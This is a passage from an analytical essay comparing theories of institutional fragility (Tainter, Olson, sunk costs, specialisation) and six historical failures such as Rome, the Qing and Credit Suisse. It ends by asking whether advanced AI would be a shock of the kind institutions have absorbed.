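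| Protection against the common and the rare threat | Loss at frequencies 0.99 and 0.01 | Loss if both become equally frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 and 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The tuned state loses much less than the evenly protected one while the old pattern lasts, but three times as much if the two threats become equally common. Even protection becomes better as soon as the rare threat makes up more than about 9 per cent of all shocks.

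This theory is persuasive because nobody in it makes a mistake. The state put every unit of protection where, on the evidence at the time, it would do the most good. Control theory has a related result, which engineers call "conservation of robustness". *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* illustrates it with the feedback that keeps the number of cells in a tissue steady. Stronger feedback damps slow disturbances better but amplifies somewhat faster ones, and no strength of feedback avoids this. Institutions have more freedom than the equations allow, because they can sometimes add an eleventh unit of protection.

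Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, reply that a sensible designer would not aim for the highest average yield. They made their planner strongly averse to very large fires, so that losing the whole forest counted as far worse than losing half of it twice. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a still stronger aversion, and fires no longer destroyed the whole forest. They expect that such a forest would also cope better with sparks in new places, because its largest stands are smaller, though they did not test this. Similarly, in the second row of the table, moving about one unit of protection to the rare threat raises the state's losses very little in normal times and nearly halves its loss if the pattern changes. Newman and colleagues warn that in other models, safety could require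 a larger sacrifice in average performance.

Real fires match one version of the model but not another. In the version that Newman and colleagues solved, fires above a given size should be eight times as common as fires above four times that size. In real forests they are about twice as common. Manning and colleagues get the real figure from a version in which firebreaks are scarce. We can't infer much about governments from either result, and Carlson and Doyle stress that they did not mean their model to represent any particular system.

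A further objection comes from biology. *Debunking the idea of biological optimisation* argues that evolution works as a series of stress tests, and that plants are robust because they are not very efficient. If institutions are similar, those that last for centuries may be the ones that never adapted closely to particular conditions, so a long life would be evidence against this kind of fragility. But that depends on how varied the tests were. If a state has faced only one kind of enemy, its survival doesn't show whether it is closely adapted to that enemy.

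Historians could check the theory by comparing what an institution spent on each threat with how often that threat had occurred. The theory would be the wrong explanation if the institution had prepared heavily for the fatal shock. It comes closer than most theories to predicting which shock will be fatal, because it implies that this will be the one the institution has the fewest defences against. The Swiss plan for failing banks fits the theory quite well, since it provided a great deal of capital and no cash.

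### The rising cost of solutions

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter thinks the danger lies in the cost of solutions. In *Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006), he observes that people solve problems by adding offices, specialists, rules, technology or troops, which he calls an increase in complexity. This usually works, and each step looks affordable. But people try cheap remedies first, so later ones bring less benefit for the same money, while the earlier ones still have to be paid for. Eventually a society may spend so much on maintaining itself that it has little left for a new emergency.

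Some of his evidence for falling returns comes from modern societies. A Soviet study of 1924 found that the first two years of schooling each raised a worker's skills by 14.5 per cent on average, the third year by 8 per cent, and the next three by only 4 or 5 per cent each. In the United States, life expectancy divided by the share of national income spent on health fell by nearly 60 per cent between 1930 and 1982. The American figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because life expectancy would have to double each time the spending share doubled just to keep the ratio constant, so almost any large rise in spending will look like a failure.

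More recently, Tainter and colleagues examined three million patents. A Utah State University article reports that research teams have grown much larger since the mid-1970s, while the number of patents per inventor has dropped. The larger teams partly explain the drop, since a patent with six inventors instead of two lowers the number per inventor even if the invention is better.

Rome is Tainter's main example of collapse. He stresses that the larger army and government of the fourth century served to hold what the empire already had rather than to win new wealth. He adds that the resulting taxes drove peasants off the land and kept the population from recovering. This second claim looks wrong for most of the empire, because archaeologists have found that rural settlement peaked in the fourth century. That evidence does not refute the weaker, general claim in Tainter's (2014) *Complexity,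 problem-solving, sustainability and resilience* that a resilient society needs spare capacity for solving problems and that accumulated complexity uses it up.

Tainter does not think collapse is inevitable. After the eastern empire lost its richest provinces to the Arabs, it halved military pay for the second time in the seventh century and gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service. It also merged provincial government into the army. The state became simpler and cheaper, and its soldiers fought better because they were defending their own farms. Western Europe avoided collapse differently. Several of its states increased their armies tenfold between 1500 and 1700, and Europeans sustained their rivalry with wealth from overseas and later with coal and oil.

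These exceptions make the theory more realistic but harder to refute. When a state's returns fall, the theory can explain its collapse, as in Rome, or its survival, by saying that it simplified or found a new source of wealth. The best evidence against the theory would be a state that collapsed while its returns were steady or rising. To find one, historians would need to know what a state spent on defence and administration over several centuries, and what it got for the money. Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, note that there is little evidence on how the complexity of societies has changed over time.

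They built a simulation of Tainter's theory instead. Its 400 people all begin as workers. When a bad year leaves too little energy for everyone, one of them becomes an administrator. Administrators produce nothing, but they make the workers they know more productive. In a good year, an unsupervised worker produces 1 unit, while n supervised workers together produce n^1.05 units.

Without administrators, the 400 people produce 400 units. If ten administrators could supervise everyone else, the remaining 390 would produce about 526. With a hundred administrators, the other 300 would produce about 399, which would erase the gain. But the society still responds to every bad year by appointing another administrator, which lowers output and makes the next shortage more likely, until all 400 people are administrators and nobody is left to do the work.

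Schunck and colleagues built the trap into their simulation's rules, under which an administrator can never go back to work and the society has no other way to respond. When they let about one person per step change roles at random, the society lasted longer. The theory is therefore most vulnerable in its assumption that offices are hard to close, since real governments do sometimes close them. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) also uses a simple model to link diminishing returns to collapse, and it too shows only that the process could happen.

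Tainter doubts that a society can simplify before it has to, and he calls Byzantium's systematic simplification "truly rare". *Resilience through simplification*, an essay on the website Resilience, accepts much of his theory but argues that choosing to simplify is still the best way for a society to prepare for shocks. Byzantium gives this argument only limited support, because it cut its costs after it had lost most of its revenue and could no longer pay for anything else.

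Added parts can create weaknesses as well as use up resources. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biological systems, points out that a new component can deal with one kind of disturbance while making the system vulnerable to another. The component is worth adding as long as the disturbances it prevents are more frequent and harmful than the ones it lets in. The new armies that the Qing raised against foreign powers created such a weakness when revolutionaries joined them. Tainter's theory doesn't tie the final shock to a particular weakness. It predicts that some shock will eventually require more resources than the society has, and any shock could do this if it were large enough.

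### Interest groups that outlast their usefulness

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that organised groups could make a state slow to change even if it had plenty of money. Heckelman's *Explaining the Rain* (2007) reviewed the evidence for this argument.

Olson argued that an interest group will usually prefer a subsidy for itself to a policy that benefits the whole country, even if the subsidy makes the country poorer. Suppose an industry earns 1 per cent of national income. If it campaigns for a policy that makes the country £1 billion richer, it receives about £10 million and bears the whole cost of the campaign. If it campaigns for a subsidy that brings it £100 million and makes the country £300 million poorer, its share of the loss is only £3 million. Such groups take time to organise because each member would rather let the others do the work,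 so a stable country accumulates more of them over time. They then resist new technologies and block the movement of money and workers to where they are now needed, a result Olson called "institutional sclerosis".

Olson's theory only partly fits the idea of harmful adaptation. Interest groups build up in quiet times, but a revolution or a lost war can destroy them. Heckelman explains that economic growth should be fastest soon after an upheaval, if people expect stability to follow. A severe shock might therefore leave a society more adaptable. The risk of harmful adaptation is greater after milder crises that leave every group in place, especially if the remedy creates new ones. For example, an emergency tax requires collectors, and the recipients of a wartime subsidy will defend it after the war.

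Olson tested his theory on American states. Older states had more union members and slower growth, and states with more union members grew more slowly. For the former Confederacy he counted age from the end of the Civil War, reasoning that the South had rebuilt its institutions afterwards. This made the southern states young, but they were also poor, and poor regions can often grow quickly by copying richer ones. Their growth is therefore weak evidence that defeat had cleared away old interest groups.

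Heckelman reviewed more than fifty later works and found the theory "generally but certainly not universally supported", a respectable record for such a broad theory. However, only a handful of those works tested whether interest groups accumulate in stable societies. Most compared stability with economic growth and assumed that interest groups linked the two. They also measured growth rather than failure, and a country can grow slowly for a very long time without failing.

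The theory would be weakened if long-stable countries turned out to have no more entrenched groups than other countries, or if they adopted new technologies and moved resources just as fast. It predicts little about the fatal shock except that the institution can survive it only by taking something from groups organised enough to refuse. An invasion that threatens all these groups equally might even make them easier to govern.

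### Reluctance to abandon an investment

Individuals can resist change even without a lobby to help them. A person who has paid for a bad meal may finish it because of the price, although the money is gone either way. Psychologists call this the sunk-cost effect. Janssen, Kohler and Scheffer suggest in *Sunk-Cost Effects Made Ancient Societies Vulnerable to Collapse* that this effect kept people in large settlements after the surrounding land had begun to fail. They present it as one mechanism among several and say it is not a universal theory.

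The delay matters because some resources fail suddenly. Leaving aside anything the settlement brings in from elsewhere, the resource part of their model, as Baller of Arizona State University sets it out, is

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K) − cHR/(R + h).

R is the local stock of a resource that regrows, such as firewood or game, K is its maximum, and H is the number of people. The first term is regrowth, and g sets its rate. The second is the harvest, where c is the most one person can take and h is the stock at which each person takes half of c.

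With the invented values g = 1, K = 1, h = 0.2 and c = 0.001, the stock settles at half its maximum when the village has 350 people. If the village grows past 360, people use up nearly all of the stock, and it can't recover until their number falls below 200. When hunting gets harder, families in simple huts might move away, but families who have spent a generation on stone houses and ceremonial buildings might stay and have children. Just over ten more people would be enough to make the stock collapse.

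In the Mesa Verde region, Pueblo farmers' villages lasted longer than their hamlets when resources became scarce. Janssen and colleagues read this as a sign of sunk costs, because villages had more invested in them. But villages may also have had better land, fuller storehouses or more people to defend them. It makes sense to stay in a house that will keep out the rain for another thirty years. Staying is a sunk-cost mistake only when people do it because of the effort they had already put into building it, and it is hard to tell from ruins which reason kept them there.

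Bird, Bocinsky and Kohler (2021), in *Maize, Construction, and Population Changes*, propose testing this more directly by looking at what people did when the area suitable for maize shrank. If they kept building, sunk costs are a plausible explanation. If they moved away, the sunk-cost theory loses much of its support in the region that inspired it. *Overexploitation of Renewable Resources by Ancient Societies* makes the broader claim that societies with larger structures seem to have overused their resources more often. However, large ruins attract more archaeologists, so small societies that stripped their land and left may have escaped notice.

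Sunk costs should matter most when conditions get worse slowly and the right response is to leave or start again. They explain much less about a sudden attack, which gives people no time to hold on to what they have already invested in.

### Skills that only a few people have

Specialisation can make a society more capable and easier to damage. In *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza simulate populations that invent and sometimes forget "tools", meaning any useful pieces of knowledge. A population is more likely to forget a tool when fewer people know it and when those people have more tools to remember. Some populations share all their knowledge, while others consist of guilds that know only their own tools.

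A population of 1,000 people divided into ten specialised guilds keeps about 3,540 tools, while an unspecialised population of the same size keeps about 2,850. The researchers then cut both populations to 200. The specialised population keeps only about 170 tools, or 5 per cent of its original number, because each guild now has 20 members, too few to maintain more than about 17 tools. The unspecialised population keeps about 850, or 30 per cent.

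A changing environment has a similar effect even if nobody dies. When conditions switch back and forth, and most tools are useful in only one set of conditions, the specialised population drops to an average of about 1,700 tools and the unspecialised one to about 2,150. This reverses the result in stable times, when the specialised population did better.

Ben-Oren and colleagues also report a much larger difference, between a specialised population that keeps 1 per cent of its tools and an unspecialised one that keeps 68 per cent. But the specialised population falls from 2,500 people to 200 and the unspecialised one only from 300 to 200, which accounts for much of the difference. The fairer comparison is also flawed, because ten guilds are too many for 1,000 people in this model, where four would preserve the most knowledge.

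The guilds also share nothing and never merge when they get small, but real craftspeople can retrain, write things down or hire a foreigner. The theory therefore applies best to small, isolated places, such as Norse Greenland in its last century, and poorly to a bank in London. It predicts that shocks are dangerous when they kill many people, isolate them or make their special skills useless. If a society survived such a shock with its rarest crafts intact and without outside help, that would be evidence against the theory.

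### Does practice make institutions better at recovering?

The opposite view is that crises prepare people for later ones. Officials who have handled one emergency know whom to call in the next, and people who have lived through a famine store more grain. Riris and colleagues found that prehistoric populations with more frequent downturns recovered better, although part of that result may come from how they measured frequency. *Critical perspectives on historical collapse* introduces twelve case studies of societies under stress. Seven of the societies went through severe transformations and five overcame the breakdown, but the twelve are a selection, so the proportion that recovered means little. The paper reports that in environmental crises over the last thousand years, people used traditional knowledge to judge new information, which suggests that old knowledge can be useful in a new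 situation.

Research on evolution suggests when practice will produce general skill and when it will produce narrow tuning. *Evolution in a changing environment* (Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues, 2013) found in a simple model that specialists take over when conditions stay the same, while generalists do better when conditions change quickly. *Tuning environmental timescales to evolve and maintain generalists* (2019) adds that conditions can also change too fast for generalists to evolve. There are many more ways to be a specialist than a generalist, so in steady conditions random mutation turns generalists back into specialists. At a moderate pace of change, specialists have time to become generalists, but generalists don't have time to change back. *Evolving generalists via dynamic sculpting of rugged landscapes* (2019) found that generalists are most likely to emerge when successive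 environments are similar, but not too similar.

The comparison with microbes is a reason to consider how varied an institution's crises were as well as how many it survived, although a state can't try out thousands of variants and let most of them die. A government that has dealt with ten floods has probably learned to build dykes, while one that has dealt with a war, a famine and a banking panic has probably learned to borrow quickly, move supplies and bargain with people it dislikes. The second government has had much more practice with unfamiliar problems, though both have recovered many times.

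Practice also doesn't rule out the other theories, because an institution can become more skilful and weaker at the same time. Suppose a state has a reserve of 100 and its first crisis uses up 30. The state rebuilds 15 before each new crisis, and experience lets it use 10 per cent less each time. The sixth crisis uses only 18, but the reserve before the seventh is down to 49. A new kind of shock that uses up 60, which the state could have survived at the start, would now destroy it. If no such shock arrives, the reserve begins to grow again from the eighth crisis on, because each crisis then uses less than the state rebuilds.

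## What distinguished the shocks that broke these institutions?

If the six fatal shocks shared a feature that the earlier, survivable shocks lacked, people could look for it in the next one. There are six obvious candidates. The last shock may have been larger than any before it, new in kind, or too fast for the institution to respond. Several shocks may have arrived together. The institution may have run down its recovery resources (what it draws on to recover, such as taxes, loyal troops or trust). Outsiders who could have helped may have stayed away. But the last shock may also have been no different from the others, and the institution may just have been lucky until then.

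### The six cases compared

In the table, "supported" means the evidence fits the feature and there is little evidence against it. "Disputed" means specialists disagree or the evidence is mixed, and "absent" means the evidence is against the feature. These ratings are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence might change several of them.

| Institution | Larger than earlier shocks | New in kind | Too fast | Several at once | Recovery resources damaged | No outside help |
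|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pueblo villages | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Disputed | Supported | Disputed |
| Norse Greenland | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Western Rome | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Supported | Supported | Absent |
| Qing dynasty | Disputed | Supported | Disputed | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Barings, 1995 | Supported | Supported | Supported | Absent | Disputed | Disputed |
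| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Absent | Absent | Disputed | Disputed | Supported | Absent |

Barings is the only clear case in which the final shock was larger than the earlier ones. Its losses in 1995 came to about 2.6 times its capital, whereas in 1890 they could not have exceeded 1.9 times, even if its Argentine securities had become worthless. Credit Suisse survived the crisis of 2008 but failed in the much milder banking panic of March 2023. The evidence on Greenland is mixed. Frachetti and colleagues write that the cooling became more marked and sustained from 1400, but the archaeologist Christian Madsen thinks the worst cold came after the Norse had gone.

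Whether a shock was new depends partly on how one describes it. The Norse had been through cold winters before, but they had never lost their ivory market. Jackson and colleagues add that the knowledge the Norse had inherited from milder Norway and from other Atlantic islands prepared them badly for the later climate. The Qing had put down many revolts, but never one that elected assemblies joined. Credit Suisse, by contrast, had survived an online bank run only five months before it failed.

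Several shocks coincided in Greenland, Rome and China. In *Rising sea levels contributed to the Norse disappearance from Greenland, study finds* (2023), Marisa Borreggine, who led the study, says researchers increasingly think the Norse faced "a myriad of challenges", including social unrest. The western Romans fought several invading groups as well as one another. In China, the railway protests drew troops away from Wuchang shortly before the mutiny.

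The explanation with the most support is damage to the resources these institutions needed to recover. The Pueblo farmers had less open land to move to, and Scheffer and colleagues suggest that the drought of 1217 and the lean decade after it may have made them more sensitive to the next drought. The Norse had fewer ships, the western Romans had less tax revenue, and the Qing had lost the loyalty of many scholars. Credit Suisse had lost the trust of customers and investors. Barings is harder to classify because its lenders still trusted it and the loss of capital was the shock itself.

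A shock can also destroy the means of recovering from it. When the Vandals captured Carthage, the western empire lost tax revenue and grain at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once.

The last column shows only whether anyone tried to help. Every failed institution lacked effective help, because a successful rescue would have prevented the failure. The eastern empire sent a fleet to help the west, and the Swiss central bank lent to Credit Suisse. British banks offered Barings capital, but on a condition that nobody could meet. The foreign powers that had helped the Qing against the Taipings stayed neutral in 1911. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* mentions that contact between Greenland and other Norse populations declined towards the end.

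### Survivors of equally bad shocks

A feature explains little if institutions often survived shocks that had it. The eastern Roman Empire is the strongest counterexample. In the seventh century it lost most of its revenue to a new enemy, the Arab armies, just after an exhausting war with Persia. Plague kept returning, and no other state helped it. It would therefore be rated "supported" on four features: novelty, several shocks at once, damaged resources and lack of help. The Qing, who scored highest of the six, had the same number, yet the eastern Roman Empire lasted another eight centuries.

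So even together, these features are not enough to bring down a state. How much an institution loses may matter less than whether it can survive on what remains, as the eastern empire could.

The Ottoman Empire survived a similar combination of troubles. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) describes a drought in the 1590s that was the worst in the empire's history, along with famine, epidemics, foreign wars and repeated rebellions. Parts of the empire lost at least half their people between the 1580s and the 1630s. The paper attributes the empire's survival partly to the state, which kept irrigation, drinking-water and supply-distribution systems running. It adds that the deaths and displacement also eased the pressure of population on resources.

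Comparing the Qing in two periods is a better test because the dynasty is the same in both. Early Qing officials moved grain from state granaries to places that needed it, and natural disasters led to little unrest. Nineteenth-century disasters were not very different, but by then corruption and neglect had weakened the granaries, and instability rose sharply.

Much else had changed too. Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China*, stress a fourfold growth in population, which left less farmland per person. They combine three pressures in a "political stress index":

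stress = hardship among ordinary people × competition among elites × financial distress of the state.

If all three pressures double, stress rises eightfold, but it stays low if any one is close to zero. The researchers multiplied the pressures because their theory holds that these reinforce one another, so the formula is an assumption, not a finding. They conclude that neither natural disasters nor foreign attacks alone could have toppled the dynasty, but both became dangerous once internal pressures were high.

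### What a database of 168 crises shows

These survivors are famous cases too, and a historian can usually find a famous case to suit an argument. Daniel Hoyer, Peter Turchin and other researchers built the CrisisDB database partly to avoid this problem. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare the consequences of 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age, such as wars, epidemics and constitutional reforms. The consequences varied widely, and knowing that a crisis had led to one of them did not help to predict the others. The researchers conclude that there was no "typical" crisis.

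*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024), a forum post about an earlier draft, reports that the team gathered 250 cases and left out those with too little data. They looked for periods when unrest or institutional trouble seemed to be rising compared with the previous fifty years or so. The median crisis lasted 22 years. About half of the crises led to civil war, but only about 5 per cent ended in some kind of collapse. Crises in the second half of a state's life were slightly more severe, yet some states survived a major crisis and later ended in a minor one.

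This is better evidence than the six cases offer against the idea that the last shock is usually the largest. However, the team measured severity by adding up bad outcomes, such as civil war, population loss and the murder of rulers, so a small shock that a state handled badly can score higher than a huge one that it handled well. The score therefore doesn't separate the size of the shock from the weakness of the state.

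The 5 per cent figure is also easy to misread, because institutions can fail without any wider collapse. In the policy brief *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) give a much gloomier summary of the same data and write that the vast majority of crises ended in massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or collapse.

### Four crises that reform eased

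A separate study, *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025), examines four milder cases from the database. Each state had rising social pressures and some violence but avoided a revolution or major civil war for at least a generation. The study gives a short history of each case, organised around the three pressures in the stress index, and looks for what the four had in common.

| Case | Main reforms | State finances | How long the relief lasted |
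|---|---|---|---|
| Early Republican Rome, 494–287 BCE | Debt relief, farmland and political rights for commoners | Apparently sound, but poorly recorded | About 150 years |
| England, from 1819 | Wider voting rights, labour laws, welfare | Mostly sound | No revolution since |
| Russia under Alexander II, 1855–1881 | End of serfdom, changes to courts and schools | Strained by the Crimean War | Until the revolution of 1917 |
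| United States, 1914–1939 | Labour rights, income tax, pensions, public works | Low debt, but little revenue at first | No civil war since |

In each case, enough powerful people accepted reforms that took some wealth or privilege from them or their class. In the United States, for example, the banker J. P. Morgan had already encouraged a compromise with striking coal miners in 1902. It also helped that all four states had expanded their territory in the preceding decades. Rome could settle poor citizens on conquered land, and its constant wars gave its leaders a reason to keep their soldiers content. Millions of people left England for the colonies and the United States, but emigration cannot be the whole explanation, because Ireland lost a larger share of its population and still had more political violence.

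Russia's relief was the shortest. Alexander freed the serfs in the early 1860s, but they had to pay for their freedom, and many ended up with less or poorer land than before. Many nobles lost their estates. Revolutionaries killed Alexander in 1881, and similar tensions ended the monarchy in 1917. Hoyer and colleagues concede that Russia's crisis was arguably "merely delayed". A historian writing in 1875 might have counted Russia as a success, so the number of successes depends on when they are counted.

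The researchers picked these cases because they turned out well, and did not compare them systematically with crises in which leaders tried similar reforms and failed. Luck alone would produce a few mild crises. The team counted up to 15 bad outcomes in each crisis. If each outcome happened independently in a third of crises, about three of the 168 would have had no more than one. Reform also seems less powerful in the full database. FJehn reports that the extent of reform was unrelated to the severity of the crisis, whereas milder crises should have had more reform if reform reliably eased them. (Severe crises might also force governments to reform, which would hide such an effect.)

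Another possible explanation for the mild outcomes is state finances. The study found little financial distress in Rome and England, and the American government had low debts and soon gained an income tax. Russia, whose finances were the most strained, had the shortest relief. Because the index multiplies the three pressures, sound finances alone could have kept stress fairly low in the other three cases. Hoyer and colleagues deny that lower stress explains the mild outcomes, but they did not compare the index in the four cases with the index in the more severe crises. If finances did make the difference, these cases fit the pattern in the first table, since money is one of the main things a state uses to recover.

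The 2026 brief nevertheless draws firm advice from these cases: reduce inequality, strengthen the state's finances and administration, and persuade elites to put long-term stability first. It offers fourteenth-century Egypt as a contrast, where Mamluk rulers spent heavily on monuments while floods and plague killed their subjects. The brief says their empire collapsed not long after the civil war that followed, but Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, so Egypt is also an example of a state that handled a crisis badly and survived.

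### Did luck run out?

If every crisis carries the same chance of failure, some institutions will survive ten crises and fail at the eleventh by luck alone. There would then be nothing special about the eleventh crisis for historians to find.

Luck played some part in the real cases. The Wuchang mutiny began after a bomb went off by accident. The western empire's recovery stalled when the general Constantius died in 421. If Japanese shares had risen in early 1995, Nick Leeson's bets on them would have made money, though he would probably have kept gambling.

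Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because in five of the six cases recovery resources seem to have been in worse condition before the last shock than before earlier ones. Accidents also happened in better times without bringing anyone down, and the Qing had crushed most of the revolutionaries' earlier uprisings. More plausibly, damaged resources made failure more likely at each crisis, and which crisis was the last depended on luck. If so, it may be possible to explain why an institution fell within a certain few decades, but not why it fell in a particular year.

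### Why the last shock always looks special

The shock that broke an institution will usually look unique in some way. Suppose a historian compares ten shocks, including the last, on six unrelated measures. If the last shock is no different in kind from the others, it has a 1 in 10 chance of being the most extreme on any one measure, but a 47 per cent chance of being the most extreme on at least one. With twenty measures, the chance is 88 per cent. Historians rarely study the shocks an institution survived as closely as the one that broke it, so they are less likely to notice what was unusual about the earlier ones.

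Whether a shock seems new in kind also depends on how much detail is used to describe it, and any shock will seem new if the description is detailed enough. When Vandals, Alans and Sueves crossed the Rhine at the end of 405 or 406, the event was familiar as an invasion of the Roman Empire but unprecedented as an invasion by those peoples at that place and time. One remedy is to judge novelty by whether the methods that had worked before still worked, and to apply the same rule to the shocks that the institution survived.

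Historians also have to decide where a crisis begins and ends. Norse Greenland's troubles spanned two centuries. Because the colony failed, the cold, the decline of the ivory trade and the plague in Norway look like several shocks at once. If it had survived, historians would probably describe them as separate crises that it overcame. Even a single team can struggle to set these boundaries. *Navigating polycrisis* dates England's Chartist period, a time of mass campaigns for political rights, to 1838–1857, while *Crises Averted* dates the crisis to 1819–1838.

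Kintigh and Ingram (2018), in *Was the drought really responsible?*, show how to avoid part of this problem. They identified periods of extreme climate in the American Southwest without considering what happened to the people there. They then dated the major transitions in seven cultural traditions and used random simulations to estimate how well the transitions would match those periods by chance. They found no statistical support for a link between climate extremes and transitions in any of the seven.

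Transitions often coincide with extreme climate by chance. If extreme climate covers 30 per cent of all years and five transitions happen at random times, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will fall in an extreme period. A drought just before a society's end is therefore weak evidence that the drought caused it, unless someone has also counted the droughts that the society survived. The result doesn't prove that drought was harmless, because a statistical test has little power when a tradition has only a few transitions.

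### What people could have recognised beforehand

A feature is useful as a warning only if people can see it before they know whether the institution will survive. The six features differ a lot in how easy they are to see that early.

| Feature | What people can check in advance | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged recovery resources | Whether the institution has rebuilt what it used in earlier recoveries | It may be able to manage with much less |
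| Several shocks at once | Whether one event could set off others or defeat several safeguards | Unrelated shocks can still coincide |
| New in kind | Whether earlier remedies would work against it | Many new things turn out to be harmless |
| No outside help | Who could help, and whether the same shock would weaken them | Helpers may refuse or set impossible conditions |
| Too fast | Whether lasting harm would come sooner than a decision and its effects | The damage may have begun unnoticed |
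| Larger than earlier shocks | How its likely size compares with the largest shock survived so far | Nobody knows the full size until it is over |

People at the time could see some of the damage to the resources needed for recovery. Credit Suisse's share price was public, and Qing officials knew how much the dynasty owed to foreign powers. The Greenlanders must have noticed that fewer ships were coming. But at Barings, the losses were in an account that the bank's managers in London had not examined.

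A study of farming societies in the American Southwest and on North Atlantic islands suggests that such signs can be informative. The researchers looked at how vulnerable people were to food shortages when extreme climate struck, and at what happened to them afterwards. ASU News' *Food security a historic factor in climate resilience* (2015) reports that the least vulnerable cases had no food shortage or extreme social change. Limits on people's social networks and movement contributed most to vulnerability. This fits the Pueblo farmers' shortage of open land and the Norse colony's isolation, but it is not independent support, since the study covered the same two regions. The researchers presumably also knew how most of their cases had ended.

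The size of a shock is the least useful warning sign, although people often notice it first. In early 1995 nobody could have compared Barings' losses with those of 1890, because the bank did not yet know about them. Novelty is easier to recognise early but produces many false alarms. Checking earlier remedies would have given good reason to worry about the Swiss plan for failing banks, which included no cash to meet a run.

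### How far six cases can rank the features

Damage to the resources for recovery is the most common feature of the shocks in the six cases, however one counts the disputed entries. If one excludes them, it appears in five cases, and the next most common feature, several shocks at once, appears in three. If one counts them in full, damaged resources appear in all six cases, while several shocks at once, novelty and size each appear in five. Speed is last or tied for last either way. The order of the other features depends mostly on how one counts the disputed entries.

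Damaged resources stand out most among the factors, but even they are only moderate evidence. If institutions had damaged resources in half of the crises they *survived*, and the damage made no difference, it would still appear in at least five of six fatal crises about 11 per cent of the time. Nobody has counted how often these six institutions had damaged resources in the crises they survived. Their histories are also uneven, because treasuries and banks leave accounts, which make financial weakness easier to find than a loss of skill or confidence.

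The six failures are enough to show that a shock can break an institution without having all of these features. Credit Suisse failed in a panic that was neither its largest nor a new kind, and western Rome failed slowly. The eastern empire survived four of the features together, so even that combination is not always fatal. To estimate how much each feature raises the risk of failure, researchers would have to score survived and fatal crises in the same way, preferably without knowing the outcomes.

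## Would advanced AI be a shock of the kind institutions have absorbed?

The six features of fatal shocks come from cases whose outcomes are known. People have to judge whether advanced AI has these features while the shock is still arriving, and they disagree about most of them. Much of the disagreement stems from different expectations about how fast AI will spread and whether institutions will still depend on people for labor and taxes.

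### The case that institutions will have time

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known argument that advanced AI would be a shock of the kind institutions have absorbed. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also consider normal technologies, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They divide progress into four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations, customs and laws change around them. A breakthrough at the first step does not by itself speed up the other three.

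Electricity is their main example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors made little difference to measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further. The company Epic built a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test results partly reflected doctors' existing suspicions of infection. Ordinary use of AI can also be widespread but light. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, but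 it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions will have many chances to intervene, because AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it. They would rather prepare society to limit damage and recover than restrict who may build or hold powerful models. They argue that if only a few companies have the technology, one leak or flaw can affect everybody.

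In a later post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say the argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the main limits on its power lie outside the AI systems. They also concede that slow institutions can cause problems as well as protect us. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the disadvantages of keeping it are clear. They leave military AI out of their essay and do not try to predict what comes after the world they describe.

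### Aircraft, reactors and medicines

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the history of aviation, nuclear energy and medicine as a good reason to doubt predictions of catastrophe, because all three fields developed standards, regulators and professional habits for handling danger. Narayanan and Kapoor add several industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining and early aviation. That competition ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of their own accidents. Although governments raced to build nuclear weapons, nuclear power never had such a race, because an accident at a power station mostly harms the country that built it. Public opposition also held the industry back.

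In these fields people can usually see the harm and trace it to a product. A crashed aircraft, for example, leaves wreckage for investigators to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media has gone less well, partly because researchers still can't agree on what harm it does. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Aviation's record is therefore good evidence about how institutions would handle a faulty AI product in an operating theatre, but much weaker evidence about how they would handle a gradual loss of skill or influence that nobody can trace to one product.

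The same record includes many restrictions. Regulators approve medicines, aircraft designs and reactors before anyone may use them. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that particular uses of AI should be regulated, but it gives less support to their opposition to licences for building the most powerful models.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that institutions can improve and still fall behind. Suppose a regulator needs three years to write a rule, and bases it on how much people use a technology when drafting begins. If use doubles every six years, it will have grown by 41 per cent when the rule takes effect. If use doubles every four months, even a regulator that works twice as fast will be further behind, because use will have grown about 23-fold in the 18 months it needs to write the rule.

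### Institutions built for expensive information

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond argues that the shape of institutions depends on what it costs to find information, strike bargains and enforce rules. If AI changes those costs dramatically, the designs of today's institutions will stop making sense.

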